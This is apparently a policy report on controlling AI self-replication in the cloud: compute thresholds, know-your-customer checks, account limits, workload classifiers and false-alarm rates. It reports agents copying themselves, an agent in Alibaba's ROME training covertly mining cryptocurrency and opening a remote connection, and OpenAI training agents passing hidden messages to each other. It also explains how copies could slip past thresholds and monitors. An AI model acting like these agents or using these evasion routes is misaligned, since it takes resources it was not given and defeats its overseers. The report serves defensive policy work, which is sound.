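Renting 3,196 servers would cost about $1.8 million a day, so most operators would run out of money long before the rule stopped them. The calculation also assumes that the rule applies to the copies. It covers only customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in one of the listed countries, so anyone else could run any number of copies without triggering the threshold.

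### Copies that need no AI chips

An agent-only copy runs on an ordinary server, so its total processing performance (TPP) under the export rule is zero. Even if a government lowered the threshold to a single AI chip, the rule would not cover such a copy.

Agent-only copies are also much cheaper, which gives an agent with limited money a good reason not to copy its weights. The consultancy's four chips would cost $440.88 a day at the on-demand rate, while the same work through DeepSeek's paid service would cost $184 to $223. The difference is larger for an agent with little to do, because a rented server costs the same whether or not it is busy. In September the consultancy's coding agents made 2.03 million requests in 27 days. Tom's Hardware estimates that the same volume would have cost about $4,200 at DeepSeek's prices, or a fifth of a cent per request. An agent that sent one similar request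 every ten seconds would spend about $18 a day, compared with $570 for a whole H100 server.

The company that hosts the model therefore has effective control over such a copy. The requests it receives contain the agent's instructions, its notes and the results of its last commands, which the server provider usually doesn't see. If several copies share one account with the hosting company, closing that account stops them all.

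The host would still have to recognise the copy, and the number of requests would be little help. An agent that sends a request every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day, whereas the consultancy's legitimate agents averaged about 75,000. The content of the requests is more revealing, since asking a model to set up a second server and install the agent's own program there looks different from asking it to correct a spreadsheet. But engineers routinely ask models to install agents on servers, and the host can't see whether a human has approved a given installation. Some customers also reach a model through a reseller, and then the host may know only the reseller's name.

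How much a host can achieve by cutting off an agent depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. Usually only the developer and a few partner clouds offer a closed model, so an agent that loses access has few other hosts to try. Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so an agent cut off by one host could apply to another. It would need a new account each time, which gives hosts further chances to check it, but they would have to share information to know that another company had already turned it away.

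Existing proposals mostly leave these companies out. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they note that the same controls could help if governments wanted to regulate such services. The exclusion makes sense for their purpose, because developers don't train advanced models by sending requests to someone else's model. But a replication rule that used the same definition would put no duty on the company best placed to recognise an agent-only copy.

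In a mixed case, an agent could set up one full copy on rented chips and have many agent-only copies use it as their model. No outside model company would then see the requests, so enforcement would again depend on the provider renting out the chips. The agent-only copies would be easier to disable, because switching off one server would leave dozens of them without a model.

### Would a much lower threshold help?

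The threshold could be lowered until a single copy crosses it, but catching the smallest of these models would mean covering practically everyone who rents a data-centre AI chip. For the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, the threshold would have to be just below 126,656 TPP, the capacity of one H100 server. It would have to be below 63,328 TPP for the model in the consultancy's test, and below 15,832 TPP, the capacity of one chip, for the smaller Qwen model in the Palisade experiment.

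Providers rarely publish how many customers they have at each size, but division gives an upper limit on how many ordinary customers would be affected. For every million H100s on the rental market, at most 1,319 customers could rent 758 chips each, and at most 125,000 could rent one server each. The real numbers would be lower because a few AI companies rent a large share of the chips. The customers renting one server would mostly be university departments, hospitals, start-ups and firms like the call-centre consultancy, which was testing whether it could save money on programming. Its four chips, running an open-weight model for dozens of agents, would have looked much like a replica from the outside.

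Whether this matters depends on what happens to a customer above the threshold. Under the November rule, the supplier must apply for a licence, and officials review each application individually. Officials could not do this for tens of thousands of customers who rent a server for an afternoon. Recording each customer's identity and emergency contact is far less work, and providers already collect much of this information for billing.

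A more modest remedy is to add up each customer's use across accounts. Otherwise, a customer could hold ten accounts with nine servers each and never appear large. There are precedents in the January 2025 rule, which added up shipments to each recipient over a year, and the November rule, which requires tracing subsidiaries to their ultimate parent company. A provider can add up use across its own accounts fairly easily by matching owners and means of payment. Adding it up across providers would require a shared customer register, which competitors would be reluctant to fill and thieves would be tempted to steal.

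Aggregation would reveal a small customer that suddenly grows, but only late. If every copy makes one more in each round, the number of copies doubles each time and passes 94 in the seventh round. The chain of copies in the Palisade experiment grew by about one every 54 minutes, and at that pace the seventh round would end after a little over six hours. Cutting the threshold to a twelfth of its level, or 1,000,000 TPP, would trigger the alarm in the third round, about three and a half hours earlier. Real copies of a large model would probably spread more slowly, since Palisade's model was small and its target servers were deliberately weak. But a lower threshold gives a provider little extra time when copies keep doubling, and the provider would need to act within hours to benefit.

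A large customer causes the opposite problem. If a company legitimately rents 5,000 servers and one of its agents starts a copy on one more, the total rises by 0.02 per cent. The company was already above every threshold, so the thresholds cannot reveal the new server. An agent working inside a business would probably start from such an account, because it would already have permission to create servers and a budget to pay for them.

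A replication rule should therefore depend very little on the amount of computing used. It could reasonably require basic identity records from everyone who rents AI chips, however few, and extend that requirement to companies that host models for others. Closer scrutiny should depend on what a workload does, or on whether the customer is running more copies than it said it would need. Licences could still be required only for the few customers who rent hundreds of chips.

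## What could identity checks on cloud customers catch?

Basic identity records for everyone who rents AI chips would be fairly cheap to keep, but a customer's name is only indirect evidence of copying. The proposals for compute providers borrow heavily from the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks have used to check their customers for decades.

### How a check works

Suppose a small software company wants to rent a server with eight AI chips. The provider collects the company's name, address, contact details and means of payment, then checks them against documents such as a certificate of incorporation or against a public register.

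The next step is to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. US rules usually define this as anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of the company or exercises substantial control over it. If five partners own equal shares, none of them reaches 25 per cent, so the provider has to ask who runs the company.

The provider then estimates the risk. It would ask further questions or refuse service if it found an owner on a sanctions list, money from an unclear source or a request for far more computing than the project needs. Because owners and projects change, the provider periodically updates the record and compares the customer's use with its stated plans. If something looks wrong, it reports the customer to the authorities.

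Cloud companies have mostly done less than this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Commerce Department's proposal for a KYC rule, draws on 2021 comments to the department from companies and others to report that US providers normally asked for an email address and a means of payment but had no common standard.

### What the banks' experience suggests

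The main US banking law in this area, the Bank Secrecy Act, had little effect at first. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that regulators didn't enforce its reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Because banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid being reported, and Congress eventually made this a crime.

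The checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, so it may be too high.

Measuring how many criminals the checks catch is much harder. Successful launderers leave no record, so nobody knows the total amount laundered or what share of it banks find. The rise in reports after 1985 doesn't help, since a bank that fears a fine will also report many innocent customers. The banking record is therefore good evidence that penalties make companies check their customers, but weak evidence that the checks stop crime.

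Beneficial owners have long been hard to identify because criminals can hide behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a US reporting duty due to start in January 2024 would help by requiring companies to disclose who controls them. A later rule permanently exempted domestic companies, according to American Banker's *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*. The article quotes Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution: "How are you supposed to know your customer when they're anonymous?" Cloud providers would face the same problem with less experience than banks have in solving it.

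### A scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim propose that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, but only on customers who use enough computing to train a leading model. They suggest initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. At the time, that would have covered only a handful of models and a few large providers. Providers already count each customer's chip-hours for billing, so they could raise warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold and finish the check before the customer reached it.

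The Commerce Department would set the threshold and revise it as training became more efficient. It would also describe the "high-risk" customers that providers must report, such as companies under export restrictions, and could order a provider to stop serving a customer that broke the rules. Egan and Heim recommend substantial fines for providers that deliberately ignore their duties, and suggest rewards for employees who report them.

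Egan and Heim briefly address replication in a footnote about an AI model that behaves like a computer worm, seeking more computing power to copy itself. They want measures to ensure that whoever obtains computing power is a "legitimate legal entity". But such a model would stay far below their scheme's threshold, and they leave aside most questions about running finished models.

Egan and Heim also suggest a light check for every cloud customer and a detailed one for only the largest, which suits replication better. They offer a partial answer to the problem of customers who spread their use over several providers. With a technique called private set intersection, two companies can find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. That would avoid a central register, though competition law may limit what rivals can share.

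### The US proposal of 2024

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 29, 2024 came close to a light check for everyone, but it covered only foreign customers. It grew out of an order that President Trump signed in January 2021. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains that hackers linked to Russia had just broken into US government networks, and that the order aimed to keep such hackers off American cloud servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added requirements about resellers and the training of large models.

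Under the proposal, every US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would have had to run a written Customer Identification Program. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an archived copy of the text, lists the minimum information required about a foreign customer: name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. Providers would have had to verify these details and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed.

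These checks had no computing threshold and covered even free trials and the cheapest virtual servers. They would therefore have reached the ordinary server running an agent-only copy, which Egan and Heim's detailed check would miss. But the company hosting the copy's model probably fell outside the definition, because its customers can't install software of their choice.

The limit to foreign customers is a more serious gap for a replication rule. Providers would have asked every applicant for enough information to establish whether the applicant and its owners were American. If they were, the provider's other duties would not have applied. This made sense for a rule against foreign hackers, but an agent in an Ohio insurance office can copy itself as easily as one in Singapore. Such a rule also gives dishonest applicants a reason to claim to be American.

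The reporting duty was even narrower. A provider would have had 15 days to report that a foreign customer was training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have included the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, and the customer's measures for protecting the weights. Running a finished model, as a replica does, would not have triggered a report.

### Objections and replies

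Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, calls the programme a "substantial new compliance regime". The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, or roughly $11,000 to $93,000 per firm. The upper estimate assumes that every American telecoms reseller also resells cloud services, which is unlikely. Even $171.7 million is only about 0.4 per cent of the estimate for US financial institutions.

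Small companies have more reason to worry than these averages suggest, because a compliance officer costs a small host about as much as a large one. i2Coalition, the trade group that filed *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), represents mostly small and medium-sized firms. The bureau responded by letting each provider fit its programme to its size and risks, and by letting US resellers adopt their supplier's programme.

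Extending the checks to American customers would cost more. The bureau expected identification, verification and record-keeping to take an employee 20 minutes per customer on average. At that rate, a million extra customers would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 170 people. That seems affordable for the industry as a whole.

Many of the people a replication rule concerns have no wish to hide from identity checks. A business whose agent starts an unwanted copy has usually opened its account under its own name. Some commenters in 2021 argued that identity checks would achieve nothing because malicious actors are clever enough to avoid them. That may well be true of state hackers, but it is a weaker objection to checks used to enforce a replication rule.

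The privacy objection is harder to answer. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans endangered privacy and trade secrets. The bureau made some concessions, such as leaving out national identification numbers and proposing that providers restrict access to the records. But even well-protected records can leak, and some people have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a dissident who rents a small server for a website. A replication rule could spare most of them by requiring identity checks only for customers who rent AI chips or pay for access to a hosted model. An agent-only copy could then still run on an ordinary server rented anonymously, but the host of its model would have checked the customer's identity.

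Allison and Triolo also doubted the legal basis. Both presidential orders relied on a 1970s law about economic emergencies, and critics feared that presidents were stretching it enough to risk a court challenge. A treaty on replication would largely remove this objection if countries passed ordinary laws to carry it out.

The Commerce Department apparently never made the rule final. Allison and Triolo expected a final version by the end of 2024 and thought complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to stop it. AGORA's copy, collected in March 2025, is still labeled "proposed". *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, an article by the identity-check vendor VOVE ID that describes events of January 2026, also treats the rule as not yet final. The duty to report training rested partly on Biden's order, which Trump has revoked. The identity checks come from Trump's own order, so a later version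 is possible.

A narrower duty has taken effect for some chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. One condition for a licence is that the receiving company runs "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The condition applies only to the exported chips, so it doesn't cover a customer who rents a server in Virginia.

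### Four customers

An escaped AI system with no legal person behind it is the easiest customer to refuse. The 2024 proposal defines a customer as either a natural person or an entity such as a company or trust. An AI system is neither, so it can't truthfully complete the form. The check would show that nobody has taken responsibility for the account, which is reason enough for the provider to refuse it. If the system gives a false identity, whether the provider catches it depends on how carefully it verifies that identity.

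Late checks could undermine this result. The proposal allowed providers to serve customers, with restrictions or closer monitoring, while still trying to verify their identities. At the pace of Palisade's experiment, one day of such access would be enough time for 26 more copies. A replication rule should therefore require providers to finish the check before giving customers access to any AI chips. Honest customers would have to wait for this check only once.

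The second customer is a system using an account that belongs to someone else. The owner passed the provider's identity check with genuine documents, so repeating the check would confirm the same details. One useful measure in the proposal was to record the time and internet address of each log-in so that the provider could keep verifying who controlled the account. An unusual log-in is a reason to call the owner at the telephone number in the identity record. The check thus identifies the victim, who may be able to say quickly whether the workload is theirs. Strict checks on new accounts would probably make existing ones more attractive to thieves, so providers would have to protect those better.

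A willing sponsor might give an agent a budget, open an account for it in his own name and let it copy itself freely. An identity check would reveal who he is, but if he is on no sanctions list and his card works, the provider has no reason to refuse him. His identity becomes useful only when the copies cause trouble and a court can fine him or order him to shut them down. That prospect may persuade him to supervise the agent from the start, but it will have less effect on someone who has no assets or lives outside the court's reach. If the sponsor is a company, holding it to account depends on tracing its real owner, which the American exemption for domestic companies has made harder.

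The fourth customer, a firm lawfully running thousands of agents, passes every step, as it should. The provider learns that it is a real company with named directors and a plausible business. If one of the agents then starts a copy that nobody approved, the identity record doesn't change. Treating a large number of agents as a warning sign would mostly flag ordinary businesses.

The record could still help with this firm if it contained a little more. Egan and Heim already propose asking customers for a general description of why they need the computing. A provider could add the firm's stated maximum number of copies and a contact who can be reached by phone at night.

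### An agent that pays its own way

The first of these customers becomes more troublesome if it can earn money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes four levels of independence. At the first, an agent relies on a human sponsor for its accounts and computing. At the second, it covers its own costs (E[R] ≥ C). Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and C is what it spends on models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. At the third, new copies appear faster than people can remove them. At the fourth, the agent also rewrites its own methods when conditions change.

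So far there is little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. The paper mentions one whose builder says it published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, enough to cover the $18 a day that a fairly busy agent-only copy might spend on model access, but only a twentieth of the $570 a day for a full copy's server. In a 2025 test built on real freelance projects, the best agent completed only 2.5 per cent of them, though newer agents probably do better.

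An agent at the second level may have plenty of money and still depend on an account in somebody's name, and it is unclear whose name that should be. The agent can hold its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone or anything with the secret key can control, so no bank needs to know who the owner is. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to record the name and address of a person or organisation as well as the wallet's address.

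What identity checks can catch depends partly on how the developer has arranged the money. If all the copies share a wallet that the developer set up, the developer is the obvious customer of record and can stop the copies by withdrawing the funds. If each copy has its own wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer, the payments point to the person who profits. In the most independent arrangement, each copy keeps everything it earns, and the developer has neither control nor income, so nobody fits the usual definition of a beneficial owner.

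One response would be to give such an agent a limited legal personality, a little like a company's, so that people could sue it and courts could make it carry insurance. *Self-Sovereign Agent* discusses this but warns that developers might use the agent as a shield against their own liability. The paper prefers a power to freeze the agent's funds, combined with continuing liability for people who helped deploy the agent or profited from it. Freezing the funds could be difficult because, as the paper also notes, nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level.

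It would be simpler to refuse service to any customer without a responsible person. Few legitimate businesses would suffer, because a lawful agent nearly always has an owner who can sign for it. The paper's objection is that central control affects "prevalence, not existence", since agents can spread across providers and countries and pay without a bank. That is probably true, but prevalence matters a great deal because, by the paper's own condition, a family of copies survives only if new ones appear faster than people remove the old ones. Each refused account slows the appearance of new copies, which gives everyone else more time to work on removing existing ones.

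### Identifiers for agents

One firm may run thousands of agents under the same account, so the account name doesn't identify the individual agent. Under proposals for agent identifiers, each agent would have its own credential, tied to a person or company responsible for it. That person or company would register the agent and sign a digital certificate stating who owns it and what it may do. When the agent requested a new server, the provider's software would check the signature and confirm that the owner hadn't revoked the certificate.

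A replication rule could require a separate signature for every copy, or for a stated number of copies over a limited period. The Beijing statement does not define human approval, and a signature requirement would make its meaning definite. If the firm that runs thousands of agents tried to start a 5,001st copy without a certificate, the provider could also refuse without knowing anything about the firm's business.

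An agent with access to its owner's signing key could approve its own copies, and a company that starts hundreds of copies a day would be tempted to let a program sign for them. In either case, the certificate would prove only that one program had approved another. A sensible rule would make the key inaccessible to agents and require a person to approve each copy, or at least each batch.

Agents without a certificate are harder to deal with, because their requests look much like those from any other program. A provider could enforce the scheme only by demanding certificates for all automated requests, including those from software unrelated to AI. That seems excessive for ordinary servers, though it may be tolerable for AI chips, which fewer customers rent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests the cruder measure of requiring a human to confirm sensitive actions. Providers could reasonably start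 by asking for this confirmation when an account first rents AI chips or suddenly requests many more. Identifiers would be most useful to honest firms, which could use them to count their agents and establish who was responsible for a particular copy.

### A name without a workload

A bank can see its customers' payments, which are often the evidence of the crime. A compute provider knows who rents a server, but usually not what is running on it. Egan and Heim concede that customers' statements about their plans are difficult to verify, and that training a model and running one can both use a lot of computing. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, designed so that they cannot look at the customer's data.

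Identity checks therefore work mainly by changing how owners and providers act. Owners who know that an investigator could trace a runaway copy back to them have a good reason to limit what their agents may do, and a provider that has an owner's phone number can ask about a strange workload before shutting it down. These two effects would justify a basic check for everyone who rents AI chips, even if it rarely caught an escaped system. But someone has to notice the copy first, because a company whose agent has just copied itself without permission can submit the same identity documents as a company running a customer-service chatbot.

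## What could account controls and monitoring of unattended workloads catch?

After accepting a customer, a provider can still limit what the account is able to do, which prevents some AI copies from starting and soon stops others, even if nobody recognises them. It can also monitor its machines for signs of a copy, but copies are hard to recognise because nearly all unattended programs are doing what their owners want.

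### Limits on the account

An agent that copies itself onto a rented server needs access to an account, permission to rent another machine, enough left in the budget to pay for it, and time before somebody switches it off. Account controls can interfere with each of these.

| Control | What it interrupts | What it misses | Cost to ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sign-in | Taking over somebody else's account | An agent that already works inside the account | A few seconds per sign-in, plus the work of managing programs' keys |
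| Limits on chips and spending | Growth beyond the limit | Copies that fit below it | Services that stall when demand jumps |
| A person's approval before capacity grows | Renting another machine | Copies on machines already rented | Delays, especially at night |
| Periodic renewal by a person | Staying in operation | Copies that spread before the renewal date | Regular paperwork, and an outage if somebody forgets |

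Heim and colleagues note that providers can already limit a customer's computing or cut it off, so limits and approvals would need new rules more than new technology.

A strong sign-in requires more than a password, usually a code from the owner's phone or a small physical key. This makes accounts harder to steal, which matters more once strict identity checks have made new accounts harder to open. Programs instead use an access key, a long secret string stored where the program can find it, and an agent that administers a company's servers usually has one. Providers can issue keys that expire within hours or that don't permit renting AI chips. With a key restricted in the second way, an agent could still restart web servers but couldn't rent a machine for a full copy of itself. The customer has to decide what each program may do and update those permissions when the work changes, which is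 a burden for a small firm.

A limit on the number of servers caps the total number of copies, though it doesn't prevent the first one. Suppose a firm uses 40 servers and has a limit of 50. At the pace of the Palisade experiment, one copy every 54 minutes, an agent would fill the ten spare servers in nine hours and could then spread no further in that account. A spending limit takes effect more slowly. Ten extra H100 servers at the November price cost $236 an hour, so they could run for 42 hours before using up $10,000 left under the limit. Tighter limits would take effect sooner, but they would also be more likely to interrupt an online shop on its busiest day.

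Requiring a person to approve every new server would come closest to the wording of the Beijing statement, but it would break the automatic scaling that many businesses depend on. A website may need more servers when no one is available to approve them. A workable version would let software add servers up to a limit that a person has set, and the provider would ask for approval only when someone or something tries to raise that limit. Employees would also review requests more carefully if there were fewer of them, because someone who receives thirty a day will soon approve them unread. As with signing keys, the agent must not be able to answer the request itself.

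A rented server normally runs until somebody switches it off, but under a periodic renewal rule it stops unless a person confirms that it should continue. Renewal can therefore end a copy that started within all the limits, even if nobody has identified it as a copy. However, weekly renewal is slow enough that a chain growing at Palisade's pace could add 186 copies before the first renewal date. With the 50-server limit as well, at most ten copies would run for at most a week, provided the person renewing the list notices ten servers that nobody ordered.

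A firm with 300 long-running jobs would spend five hours a month on renewals if each job took a minute to renew every month. It could renew them all with one click, but that would also renew any unapproved copy among them. Essential services, such as a hospital's booking system, would need several contacts, long warnings or an exemption so that they don't stop when the responsible employee is on holiday.

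These costs are a good reason to start with AI chips, but controls on those chips alone would miss agent-only copies. The company that hosts their model could set a spending limit for each access key. However, a fairly busy agent spends only about $18 a day, so the limit would have to be tight to stop one extra copy.

### Mining on chips that were already paid for

All these controls except sign-in act when an account grows or a scheduled date arrives. An agent can also misuse machines that its owner has already rented and wants to keep. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's ROME model, describes a case from the model's training, when agents practised tasks by running code on the team's servers.

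Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which checks network traffic, flagged a burst of violations from these servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The engineers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, they compared the times of the alarms with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. Without being instructed to, the agent had diverted AI chips to mining and opened a remote-access connection to an outside address, of a kind that can bypass filters on incoming traffic.

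The agent didn't copy itself, but the case is a fair test of the account controls, and none of them would have helped. The team had signed in properly, had already rented the chips and would have renewed the job. The mining didn't need another server. Network traffic revealed the mining, but showed only which machines were involved and when. The team found out that the agent was responsible only from its own logs of the agent's actions, which a provider wouldn't normally have.

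Cryptocurrency mining is also easier to recognise than an AI agent copying itself. Mining software typically has to keep reporting its results to an outside network, and security companies know many of the addresses and message formats it uses. A copy of an AI agent sends and receives the same sort of traffic as any other AI service.

Chip use can reveal mining too. In 2019, Gangwal and colleagues detected covert mining from counters built into the hardware, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recount in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Gangwal's team expected that miners could hide by working less intensively, though they would earn less. An agent that slowed down to avoid attention would face a similar loss if it pays for its own server, but would lose only time on somebody else's.

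### What a provider can see

Providers have a fairly detailed view of workloads even without the customer's data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often already collect technical measurements to keep their machines healthy and improve their service. The table lists what a provider could learn about a copy from each type of information.

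| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it could show about a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Bills: type of server, number, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly falsify it | An additional server, and when it started |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | A large file going to a new server, which then starts working |
| How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | That the new server is probably running a model |
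| Code, data and weights | No | That the model and program are the same as on the first server |

Only the code, data and weights would identify a copy with any certainty. The other measurements show only that a new server is running some model, which also happens when a company expands its chatbot service.

Providers have a harder time measuring chip activity when a customer rents "bare metal", a whole machine on which the customer controls all the software. The provider still runs the network and bills the customer, so it can count servers and measure traffic, but it may not know how the customer is using the chips.

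### Telling training from running a model

Most research on recognising workloads has tried to distinguish training from other work. Heim and colleagues explain that large training runs stand out because thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. When a model is answering requests, the load on its chips varies from moment to moment.

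Heim's team found encouraging but limited evidence that software could use such differences. Classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the jobs in such studies themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs would be more varied. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a provider had to report every suspicion to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliable classification as an open question, including whether a provider could tell that a running model was taking part in a cyberattack.

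In 2026 tests, Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time about whether a chip was training a model. It mistook 3.06 per cent of other workloads for training. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier to detect them. Against the hardest disguises it hadn't seen before, its accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent.

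Accuracy also depended on the type of chip. A classifier trained on data from one type of data-centre chip was more than 90 per cent accurate on the others, but one trained on data from consumer chips was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. A provider would therefore have to retest its classifier whenever it bought a new type of chip.

Measurements from outside the computer don't depend on software that a customer might control. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to a single H200 chip and recorded its power use ten million times a second. A classifier given five seconds of these readings could distinguish training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Fitting a probe to every chip would be a large job, however.

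A power meter for the whole building would be far cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm of training, which alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In small-scale tests, the only disguise that worked raised the computing needed for training by 93 to 267 per cent. The power data were simulated, so the method is still unproven in a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

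A copy doesn't need to train anything, so Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would correctly label a full copy "not training". Kimpson and colleagues treated a data centre running models for customers as an innocent case that their detector should ignore. Gargiulo's probe could establish that a chip was running a model, but thousands of honest customers rent chips to do that. None of these tests would detect an agent-only copy.

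As Heim and colleagues suggest, a provider could still use classification to expose a false description by comparing its measurements with the customer's stated plans. If a film studio rents chips to produce special effects and the measurements begin to resemble those of a language model, the provider has a reason to contact the studio. This would help against a hijacked account or an agent that diverts its owner's machines, as ROME did. It would not catch an AI company's agent starting one more copy of itself, because the company had already said it would run models.

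### When the provider can't look inside

Many newer processors, including the H100, support confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area that hides its code and data from the provider. The provider can still see the bill, the power use and the amount of traffic, so confidential computing would not weaken the first signs that an AI copy is running.

Confidential computing hinders later investigations. A court could in principle order a provider to examine a suspicious server, but if the server uses confidential computing, the provider has nothing readable to hand over and the investigator depends on the customer's cooperation. Heim and colleagues count this as an advantage internationally, because customers could trust a foreign provider whose government can't force it to reveal their data.

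The same technology could also give a provider information it now lacks. The protected area can produce a signed statement that a particular program is running, without revealing anything else. Heim's team hoped that customers would use such statements to prove, for example, that a model had passed a safety test. In 2024, however, nobody had fully proven the methods in commercial use.

A statement about the program wouldn't show whether a copy is allowed, because approved and unapproved copies contain the same software and would produce the same statement. The provider would need a separate approval for each copy, such as one of the signed certificates proposed for agents, and could then check that the certificate belonged to the protected area using it. This could work well for honest customers who want to prove how many copies they are running. Others could rent servers without the feature,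 unless a rule made it compulsory.

### Almost everything runs unattended

If a provider can learn little from the type of workload, it might flag workloads that run for weeks, spend money and start new servers with nobody directing them, as a self-copying agent does.

Most cloud computing runs unattended. Websites serve visitors all night, payroll software runs at the end of the month, and a laboratory may leave a simulation going for weeks. Automatic scaling starts new servers, billed to the customer, without anyone approving them. Businesses buy AI agents so that staff don't have to supervise the work.

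A provider also can't see whether a person is involved. At best, it knows when somebody last signed in and whether later commands used a program's access key. Engineers often manage servers entirely through scripts, so a closely supervised system may show no human sign-in for months. A sponsor who lets his agent copy itself can make it look supervised by signing in every morning.

More access to the data might help less than one would expect. According to the timeline in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), agents that OpenAI was training began leaving messages for one another on May 12, 2026, on an internal server meant for software packages. OpenAI was free to inspect its own systems, but it did not discover the messages until July 4, after the agents had used the server so heavily that it failed. The company cleared the messages, and four days later the agents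 had a new message board. OpenAI was running an enormous training programme and may not have been looking for such behaviour, but a provider with a million customers and no right to read their files would have a harder job.

### Ten forbidden copies in a million accounts

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider has one million accounts with unattended workloads, and ten of them are running forbidden copies (these figures are invented). A test that flags 99 per cent of the forbidden accounts and 1 per cent of the innocent ones will catch practically all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent accounts.

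The share of alarms that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of accounts that are forbidden, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. If one account in 100,000 is forbidden, and monitoring flags 99 per cent of forbidden accounts and 1 per cent of permitted ones, about one alarm in a thousand is correct.

If an employee needs half an hour to check each alarm, one round of testing requires about 5,000 hours of review, or nearly three years of one person's work. Repeating the test every day would require more than 600 full-time reviewers. The provider could avoid most of this work by not rechecking customers it has already cleared, but an agent at one of those customers might copy itself the next day.

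A higher detection rate would make almost no difference, since the test already misses only a tenth of a case on average. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to one in 100,000 before half the alarms were correct. No published test comes near that. Rahman and Tajdari measured a rate of 3.06 per cent for training, which would mean 30,600 false alarms in this example. Kimpson and colleagues reached 0.1 per cent by watching a simulated data centre for a whole day, which would still mean 1,000 false alarms.

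Heim and colleagues largely avoid this problem by looking only at very large customers, since a provider can examine twenty companies closely even if its classifier is often wrong. A replication rule can't use size to narrow the list of customers, so it needs another way to do so.

A provider could combine tests. Suppose a second test catches 90 per cent of forbidden accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones, independently of the first test. If the provider investigates only accounts that both tests flag, false alarms fall from 10,000 to 100.

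In practice, the tests would often make the same mistakes. A start-up whose chatbot suddenly becomes popular will rent more servers, send them large files and run models on them, so its bills, traffic and chip use will all look suspicious. If the second test also flags a fifth of the customers that the first one wrongly flagged, 2,000 false alarms remain. Repeating a test cancels out random errors, but a customer whose normal business resembles copying will trigger it every time.

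The provider could get better results by testing only the unattended accounts where a program, using its own key, has just rented more AI chips than the customer declared in advance. Suppose 2,000 of the million accounts meet this condition, including eight of the ten with forbidden copies. The first test alone would then find practically all eight and produce about 20 false alarms.

| Method | Forbidden accounts found, out of 10 | False alarms | Correct alarms |
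|---|---|---|---|
| One test on all accounts | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Two tests with unrelated errors | 8.9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| Two tests with overlapping errors | 8.9 | 2,000 | 1 in 225 |
| Narrow trigger, then one test | 7.9 | 20 | 2 in 7 |

The narrow trigger leaves two accounts untested. They might contain agent-only copies, or full copies on chips that the customer had declared but wasn't using. A provider would have to accept such gaps to keep the number of alarms manageable. Its staff could call every customer if there were 28 alarms, but with 10,000 they would probably start dismissing alarms unread and miss the real copies anyway.

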